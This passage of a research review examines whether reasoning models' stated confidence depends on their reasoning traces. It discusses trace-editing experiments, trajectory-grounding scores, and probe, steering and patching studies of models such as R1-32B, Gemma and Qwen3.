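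A limited search found no experiment that adds or deletes only hesitation markers in a reasoning model's trace, keeps every claim the same and asks for confidence again. In the counting example, a researcher could delete "Wait" and "Hmm" in one version and add three more of each in another. A third could add neutral words such as "Now" to control for length. A fourth could keep the original wording but mention 22 as a possible answer. If only the fourth lowered the stated confidence, the model would be responding to the alternative answer rather than the hesitation markers.

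### Swapping the answer

If stated confidence reflects a judgment about a particular answer, it should change when the answer changes. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested this with two ordinary models, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model the same question with different answers, including up to 30 of the model's own answers to each TriviaQA question. For each answer, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each confidence level.

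They compared the results for pairs of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap. For most pairs of answers it was close to 0, and Seo and colleagues call confidence "nearly answer-independent".

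They count distributions with a divergence of up to 0.1 as similar, which is fairly generous. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to the top confidence level and 10% to the next level for one answer, but 50% to each for another. The divergence is about 0.10, right at the threshold, even though the second answer is five times as likely to get the lower rating.

Another test by Seo and colleagues supports their conclusion more directly. When they replaced the answer with meaningless padding, the models still gave high confidence. After they fine-tuned the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same questions, hiding the answer lowered confidence considerably, and the average AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.56 to 0.77 for Llama and from 0.53 to 0.77 for Gemma.

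Before this training, the models' confidence was hardly better than chance, so it isn't surprising that this confidence didn't depend on the answer. Other experiments found a connection. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) blocked parts of the model's attention in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* and found that confidence draws on the answer's tokens. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), advice that agreed with the model's earlier answer raised confidence more when the model couldn't see that answer, probably because confidence was already mostly above 0.9 when it could.

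### Replacing and hiding parts of the trace

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, extended the answer-swapping test to whole traces. They tested Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, in two sizes, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared it with VL-Calibration, a version of Qwen3-VL that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to state better calibrated confidence. Both models described the image, reasoned about it, answered the question and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

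In the first experiment, the researchers had another model rewrite the description or the reasoning, or they substituted a different answer. They used the same measure and threshold as Seo and colleagues. The table shows how often confidence stayed similar after each change, for the 4-billion-parameter models across four maths benchmarks.

| Part replaced | Base model | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
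| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Yang and colleagues interpret the high percentages as evidence that confidence is largely independent of the trace. That is reasonable for the answers, but less so for the image descriptions and the reasoning. The rewriting model had instructions to describe the image correctly in different words, or to reach the same answer by a different method. Two good arguments for the same answer should produce about the same confidence. The base model's confidence still changed noticeably after most changes to the reasoning, so it may be too sensitive to wording or method.

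In the second experiment, the researchers left the trace in place but blocked the model's attention to a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the trace's tokens as it stated its confidence. The model could still see the answer. Average confidence fell slightly as they hid more of the trace, then rose again when they hid all of it.

Yang and colleagues expected that if the model were evaluating its reasoning, its confidence would fall steadily as they hid more of the trace. But hiding half the tokens is different from hiding all of them. Random gaps leave fragments of text that the model is unlikely to have seen in training, and low confidence is a sensible response to an argument with so much missing. When the whole trace is hidden, the model has only the question, the image and an answer, and many models then give high confidence by default.

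### Confidence before and after a "wait"

The third experiment in the same paper tests hesitation markers directly. Yang and colleagues searched the models' traces for phrases such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake", and found at least one in 22.5% of the base model's traces and 57.2% of VL-Calibration's. They cut each of these traces just before the marker and again at the end of the sentence that followed it. At both points they attached the model's original final answer and calculated the model's expected confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

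The two confidence values differed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the base model and 49.0% for VL-Calibration. Neither model's confidence tended to fall after the hesitation. In one example, the base model hesitated six times, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

This is the best evidence so far against the narrow form of self-observation, at least for these models. If the word "wait" lowered confidence by itself, average confidence should have fallen, especially since the next sentence often expressed doubt.

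The VL-Calibration result is weaker evidence against the broad form because the final answer was held fixed. In the counting example, the model first gets 26 and then writes "Wait, 24 is on both lists." If confidence in the final answer, 23, is measured before and after this sentence, it should rise, since the sentence is the reason for changing 26 to 23. A "wait" that questions the final answer should lower confidence. These rises and falls could cancel out, and about half of VL-Calibration's changes were larger than 0.02. Sorting the markers by whether they support or challenge the final answer would show whether this happened.

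### The trajectory-grounding score

Yang and colleagues propose two scores for how much a model's confidence depends on its trace. The first, TGS-self, is the average difference in confidence with and without access to the trace,

TGS-self = E[μ(C | trace) − μ(C | hidden trace)]

where μ(C | …) is the expected confidence, from 0 to 1, in that condition, and E is the average over questions. They interpret a positive score as a sign that the model relies on its trace, and a score near zero as a sign that it ignores the trace. They call a negative score "anti-grounding". The table shows averages over ten benchmarks, with 95% confidence intervals for TGS-self.

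| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | TGS-self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 (0.033 to 0.053) |
| VL-Calibration, 4B | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.013) |
| Base, 8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 (0.065 to 0.095) |
| VL-Calibration, 8B | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 (−0.029 to −0.005) |

Calibration training clearly lowered TGS-self, although the smaller model's negative score is indistinguishable from zero and the larger model's is only just significant (p = 0.049).

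A model can use its trace and still get a negative TGS-self score. Suppose a model gets five of ten questions right and, without its traces, states 90% confidence in every answer. Reading the traces exposes problems in the five wrong answers, and the model lowers its confidence in those to 50%. Average confidence falls from 90% to 70%, so TGS-self is −0.2, but AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1.

Something similar seems to happen with R1-32B in Yoon and colleagues' data. Its average confidence on NonambigQA was about 69% with the complete trace and 82% without it, which gives a score of about −0.13. The comparison is rough because the model also had to answer again when it had no trace. Its AUROC was 0.749 with the trace and 0.618 without, so it makes good use of its trace, yet it would have the most negative score of all. Comparing AUROC with and without the trace would be a better test of whether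 VL-Calibration uses its traces.

The second score, TGS-pair, compares a model's confidence in a good trace with its confidence in a version that has a single error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. Calibration training lowered the average score from 0.059 to 0.053 for the smaller model and from 0.084 to 0.065 for the larger one. All four averages are positive, so the models gave the flawed versions slightly lower confidence.

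It isn't clear how large this difference should be. When the error was in the description or the reasoning, the final answer was still correct, and the stated confidence is supposed to be about the answer. The errors were also easy to miss, since they typically changed 1% to 2% of the words. When another vision-language model was asked which version contained the error, it chose correctly in only about three quarters of the pairs, compared with half for guessing.

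### Whether the results conflict

Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration of reasoning models to what happens in the trace, while Yang and colleagues find that confidence is largely independent of the trace. They disagree partly because they measure different things. In R1-32B, the trace improves the ranking of right and wrong answers and lowers average confidence. TGS-self measures only the drop in average confidence and gives the model a worse score for it.

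The models also differ in how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The base vision-language models were close to chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56. So were the untrained models in the ADVICE study and the four that Theron tested. If a model's stated confidence is 95% whatever happens, it can't depend much on the trace. R1-32B's confidence was much more informative, so an edit could disturb it more.

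VL-Calibration doesn't fit this explanation. Its confidence predicts errors about as well as R1-32B's does on factual questions, but on most of these tests it changes less than the base model's when the trace is altered. The model may have learned in training to judge its chances of being right mainly from the image, the question and the answer. That would be consistent with direct access. It would also be consistent with the question-type account, because some kinds of image problem are harder than others.

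Another difference is that R1-32B learned to write long traces in training, while the base vision-language models were prompted to reason. This difference doesn't seem decisive. When Yoon and colleagues prompted three ordinary 32-billion-parameter models to imitate examples of R1-32B's reasoning, AUROC on TriviaQA rose by 7 to 17 points. A prompted trace can therefore make confidence more informative, at least in a model of that size. Yoon and colleagues also found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grows with model size, so models of 4 or 8 billion parameters may make less use of their traces.

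Qwen3-32B can run with reasoning on or off, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. In Yoon and colleagues' main results, its figures with reasoning on are identical to those of QwQ, a different model, on every dataset, which looks like a copying error. But in a separate run where the models stated their confidence by choosing a phrase without a number, Qwen3's AUROC was 0.778 with reasoning on and 0.673 with it off on TriviaQA, and 0.710 and 0.600 on NonambigQA. Jeripity Venkata found almost no difference between the two modes in Gemini and Claude, but those models wrote out their reasoning in both.

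A more direct comparison would be to hide R1-32B's traces the way Yang and colleagues did, while keeping its answers fixed. If AUROC fell to around 0.6, the trace would be contributing most of the useful information in R1-32B's confidence. If AUROC stayed above 0.7, the question and answer would be enough to provide most of that information, and the improvement that Yoon and colleagues saw as the trace progressed might come mainly from the model settling on better answers.

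## Measurements and interventions inside the model

Any edit to a trace changes both what a reader sees and what the model computes. Researchers who have a model's weights can avoid this by leaving the text unchanged and measuring or altering the hidden states. Most of this work uses three methods.

### Probes, steering and patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. A researcher records the hidden state h at some position in many traces, labels each trace (for example, by whether its answer was right), and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b separates the two groups. If the probe can predict the labels of new traces, the hidden states contain information about the label.

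A steering direction is a list of numbers that the researcher adds to the hidden state while the model runs. It is often a difference between two averages:

v = mean(h | high confidence) − mean(h | low confidence)

The researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the push, and checks whether the output changes.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. In the counting example, the model could rate its answer normally, then rate it again with the 23 scrambled so that it has nothing to evaluate. If copying the state at one position from the first run into the second restores the 85% rating, that position carries information that the stated confidence depends on.

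Finding information in a model's hidden state with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. The hidden state reflects almost everything in the text so far, so a probe with enough labelled examples can find many things that have no effect on the output. For example, Kumaran and colleagues' probes could read Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence at a token shortly after its answer, but steering or patching at that token didn't change the stated confidence. A probe for right answers may also just learn to recognize easy questions.

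Steering has a different weakness. A strong enough push may change the output even if nothing similar happens when the model runs normally.

### Information that the text doesn't show

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning would lead to the right answer. The probe worked before the model had written any tokens, and did better than a classifier that read only the generated text. No trace exists at that point, so the model can't have got this information from its own hesitation.

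However, every attempt at a question starts from the same hidden state, so a probe at that point gives them all the same score. The probe can identify questions the model is likely to get wrong, but it can't predict which of 20 attempts at a question will fail. This fits the question-type account as well as it fits direct access.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal states before it gave that answer. They studied two large reasoning models, the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained the probes on MMLU questions and tested them on other MMLU questions and on GPQA-Diamond. Probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so they used a version that combines the states from all the tokens so far. They compared this probe with a reader model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the same part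 of the trace and judged whether the trace had reached an answer.

On MMLU, the probe could predict R1's final answer almost from the start, long before the reader could. In one example, R1 is asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gives one option over 90% probability before the trace begins, and its confidence doesn't change as R1 writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the reader both started near chance and improved at similar rates.

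The early gap on MMLU doesn't establish privileged access. The reader could answer "N/A" if the trace didn't yet point to an answer, an option meant to discourage it from solving the question itself. A strong model that did solve it could often predict R1's answer, because many MMLU questions only require recall. The result is better evidence that R1 can keep weighing options in its trace after it has in effect chosen one. The trace's length and repeated checking would then be weak evidence of uncertainty.

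R1-32B behaved differently from the full-size model. On MMLU, probes on the distilled models with 7 to 32 billion parameters improved little until late in the trace. This may help explain why editing R1-32B's traces changed its stated confidence so much, since a model that is still working out its answer as it writes is more likely to depend on the text.

If a probe finds errors that neither the text nor the stated confidence reveals, this supports the direct-access account's claim that the model has an internal signal that an outside reader lacks. It also undermines the account's claim that the model's stated confidence reports that signal. To support that second claim, researchers need evidence that the signal affects the stated confidence.

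A probe doesn't always predict correctness better than the model's outputs do. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, trained probes on Gemma 4 31B with its reasoning mode off, using hidden states from just after the answer. The probe for correctness reached an AUROC of about 0.66, and a formula that combined two kinds of stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option did about as well.

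### How a model computes its stated confidence

A model might work out its confidence from the question and answer only when asked, which Kumaran and colleagues call just-in-time computation. Or it might evaluate the answer right after writing it and retrieve the result later, which they call cached retrieval.

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, without a reasoning trace. The prompt gave the question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten confidence phrases. The model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the instructions can't affect the activations at the line break. If those activations carry a confidence signal, the model must have computed it without being prompted to.

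Steering at the line break did change the rating. It worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62, whereas steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. That order suggests that the information moves from the line break to the place where the model states its confidence.

For the patching test, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and confidence dropped to the lowest level. Restoring the original state at the line break in one layer recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none. They also swapped the line-break states of different questions, leaving the question and answer in each prompt unchanged. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer.

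Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt. Preventing the last token from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Preventing it from attending to the line break changed about 21%. Gemma therefore seems to rely mainly on an evaluation it has already made. The recovery in the patching test was only partial, so other routes may also contribute.

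The stored evaluation contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and adding the hidden state at the line break explained another 38%. Near-ties between tokens, like the one involving the comma in the counting example, therefore account for little of Gemma's confidence in short factual answers.

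Gemma's early evaluation may be based on how well the answer fits the question, which another model could also assess, rather than on information only Gemma has. The experiments show when and where Gemma computes the evaluation, but not whether another model would produce the same one.

They also found that Gemma's rating of an answer depends partly on how the model is asked. Gemma rated each answer once when giving it and again when shown it in the prompt, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.63. Changing only the scale matters less. When Cheng and colleagues asked reasoning models to rate the same proposed answers from 0 to 9, from 1 to 100, and as low, medium or high, the rank correlations between scales were 0.91 to 0.98. They calculated each rating from the model's probabilities instead of sampling it, so these correlations don't measure how much single reports vary by chance.

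Kumaran and colleagues repeated part of their study on one reasoning model, the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small. The model wrote traces of up to 1,024 tokens for TriviaQA questions, then rated its answers with the full trace in the prompt. Patching and swapping states at the line break still affected the rating. Erasing the information there by substituting an average state had disrupted Gemma's ratings but made no difference to Magistral's.

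The probes suggest a reason. In Magistral, information about the coming rating built up over the trace, and the probes could read it about as well at the trace's last token as at the line break. The model could therefore get it from the trace if the line break was unavailable. The buildup is compatible both with self-observation, in which the model follows the arguments as they accumulate, and with an internal estimate that improves as it reasons. Magistral also gave the top rating about 92% of the time, so there was little variation to explain.

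### Confidence as readiness to commit

Even if stated confidence comes from an internal evaluation, that evaluation may not estimate the chance of being right. In Kumaran's later study, models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran then compared how well stated confidence predicted that decision with how well it predicted correctness, by subtracting the second AUROC from the first.

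The four reasoning models (Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B) each ran on four benchmarks. Their stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, with a median gap of 0.16. The median gap was 0.13 for four models without reasoning. A score based on the probability of the chosen option had an average gap near zero.

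A gap of this size can appear even when the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose the confidence always equals the model's chance of being right and is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the model withholds every answer below 50%. Confidence then predicts whether the model answers with an AUROC of 1, but it predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.83, a gap of 0.17, because even an answer with 60% confidence is wrong 40% of the time.

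Kumaran recognizes that a cut-off can produce a gap, and tries to rule out this explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities can predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that part of stated confidence is related to commitment and not to truth.

This is less decisive than it sounds, because mistaken beliefs about correctness would have the same effect. If a model wrongly judges a good answer to be doubtful, it will both rate the answer low and withhold it. The rating and the decision would then be related to each other but not to correctness. Stated confidence could still be the model's best estimate of its chance of being right, even if that estimate is poor.

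The analysis is weaker still for reasoning models. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had option probabilities, stated confidence predicted correctness better than the option probabilities did, so removing what those probabilities predict can't remove all the information the model has about its accuracy. The reasoning models also had their traces in context both when they rated their confidence and when they made the decision. A passage expressing doubt could both lower the rating and lead the model to withhold the answer.

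The internal measurements cover only Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 without reasoning. In Gemma 4, a probe just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. At the end of the question, the AUROC was 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the signal therefore appears once there is an answer to evaluate, which the question-type account doesn't predict.

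Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the part of its confidence direction that was unrelated to the option probabilities. Steering toward low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Steering toward high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model already withheld few answers.

### One direction for confidence and backtracking

The common-cause account predicts that altering one internal state will change both the stated confidence and the visible hesitation. Cheng and colleagues tested this on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. They stopped each trace at its answer proposals, asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and compared the hidden states for high and low ratings. This comparison gave them a confidence direction without using data on backtracking.

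They then pushed the hidden state along this direction at the end of an answer proposal and measured the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or another word that signals backtracking. In a second experiment, they applied a weaker push at every token while the models continued from a proposal in mid-trace.

| Model | Push toward | Stated confidence (0–9) | Probability of a backtracking word | Further answer proposals |
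|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Low confidence | −3.5 | +0.36 | +6.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B | High confidence | +1.2 | −0.22 | −6.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Low confidence | −3.3 | +0.42 | +4.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | High confidence | +1.0 | −0.22 | −2.0 |
| R1-32B | Low confidence | −5.2 | +0.40 | +3.3 |
| R1-32B | High confidence | +0.9 | −0.34 | −4.4 |

Steering toward low confidence lengthened the rest of the trace by about 2,500 tokens on average, and steering toward high confidence shortened it by about 1,300, with little loss of accuracy. The researchers found the steering direction from stated confidence alone, but it also controls trace length, backtracking and repeated checking.

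Pushing the model toward high confidence seems to affect its wording too, judging from examples. On one competition problem, Olmo proposed the right answer, 107, and then wrote "maybe the answer is smaller". When pushed toward high confidence, it wrote "So I'll go with 107" and stopped.

The columns of the table come from slightly different interventions. Cheng and colleagues chose the best layer and source dataset separately for confidence and for backtracking, although the directions from different datasets were very similar. The single pushes were also extreme. At full strength, the added vector was as large as the model's average hidden state at that layer, while Kumaran and colleagues mainly used vectors 6% or 15% of that size.

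Cheng and colleagues found similar evidence with a gentler intervention, steering toward high confidence from the first token at a tenth of full strength. Traces became 8% to 20% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. On AIME 2026, Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. The steering probably removed some useful hesitation.

Confidence tends to rise toward the end of a trace, so the direction might only represent how far along the model is. To check this, the researchers built another version of the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. This version kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

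In the reverse test, a direction that separated final proposals from earlier ones changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but barely changed stated confidence. Stated confidence differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points between full pushes one way and the other, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction. In Olmo and Qwen, this second direction seems to act mainly on word choice, promoting or suppressing words such as "But" and "However". A model can therefore become more likely to write "But" with little change in its stated confidence. Cheng and colleagues applied this push while the model was stating its confidence, so the result doesn't show how writing the word would affect confidence.

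It is less clear how much the shared state matters when the model runs without steering. In that case, the rank correlation between stated confidence at a proposal and whether the model stopped there was only 0.15, where the highest possible value was 0.59. Among traces with wrong answers, the correlation was 0.01.

In two of the models, the hidden state's position along the confidence direction correlated more strongly with stopping than stated confidence did. On a smaller test set, the correlations were 0.49 for Olmo and 0.64 for Qwen, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence. In traces with wrong answers, stated confidence was almost unrelated to stopping, but the internal measure still had correlations of 0.36 for Olmo and 0.58 for Qwen.

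For R1-32B, the internal measure did not correlate with stopping. In all three models, though, it correlated negatively with the probability of a backtracking word (−0.46 to −0.68). This matters for the common-cause account because the measurement comes before the model writes the word.

But it doesn't come before all hesitation. A model may have written thousands of tokens before it proposes an answer, and its hidden state depends on them. Earlier doubts in the text could produce the low-confidence state, which then produces both a low rating and more doubts. In that case the common-cause and self-observation accounts would each be partly right.

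Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that the text of a reasoning trace affects what the model does next. When they replaced a confident final proposal with a hedged one that gave the same answer, all three models became more likely to backtrack. Adding a confident sentence after a mid-trace proposal made them more likely to stop reasoning soon after. Part of this second effect came from repeating the answer, since a neutral sentence with the same answer had between two fifths and two thirds of the effect.

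Researchers could better separate the two accounts by comparing proposals that have the same internal measure but different amounts of earlier hesitation. If the internal state is the only link between hesitation and stated confidence, confidence should not depend on the amount of hesitation in this comparison. If it still does, the model is also using the text in some way that the measure doesn't capture.

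### Reconsideration in confident and unconfident traces

Boppana and colleagues looked for a link between hesitation and internal confidence without steering the model. They classed a trace as high-confidence if the probe gave the model's final answer at least 90% probability throughout the trace. Of R1's 522 MMLU traces, 215 qualified. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each step of every trace.

| Event | Rate per 1,000 steps, high-confidence traces | Rate per 1,000 steps, other traces |
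|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 |
| Sudden realization | 4 | 9 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 |

Reconsiderations were about twice as frequent in the less confident traces, which is the pattern a common cause would produce. According to the abstract, such events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's predictions. That is hard to reconcile with 15 reconsiderations per 1,000 steps in traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%.

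The comparison is also biased towards the result in two ways. First, harder questions probably lead to both lower probe confidence and more reconsideration, and the study doesn't compare attempts at the same question. Second, if a reconsideration lowers the probe's confidence below 90%, the whole trace moves into the other group, so the high-confidence group can contain only reconsiderations that had little effect.

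If a loss of internal confidence causes hesitation, the loss should come first. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as in other stretches. The pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for gpt-oss-120b, hesitation seemed to come before the shift. The results also changed with the size of the window and the definition of a shift. Boppana and colleagues conclude that hesitation and these shifts have no consistent relationship in time.

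The probe in this study measures how predictable the model's final answer is, not the model's confidence that the answer is right. A model can predictably choose an option because the alternatives look worse and still have low confidence in it. The researchers didn't ask the models for their confidence, so the study links hesitation to an internal state but not to stated confidence.

In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, models trained only on confidence labels, with no examples of self-checking, came to check themselves more when their confidence was low. This could well happen if stated confidence and self-checking depend on the same internal state. But fine-tuning can have side effects throughout a model, and the result doesn't identify a particular state that controls both. A more direct test would be to find a confidence direction before and after this training and see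 whether it gains influence over self-checking.
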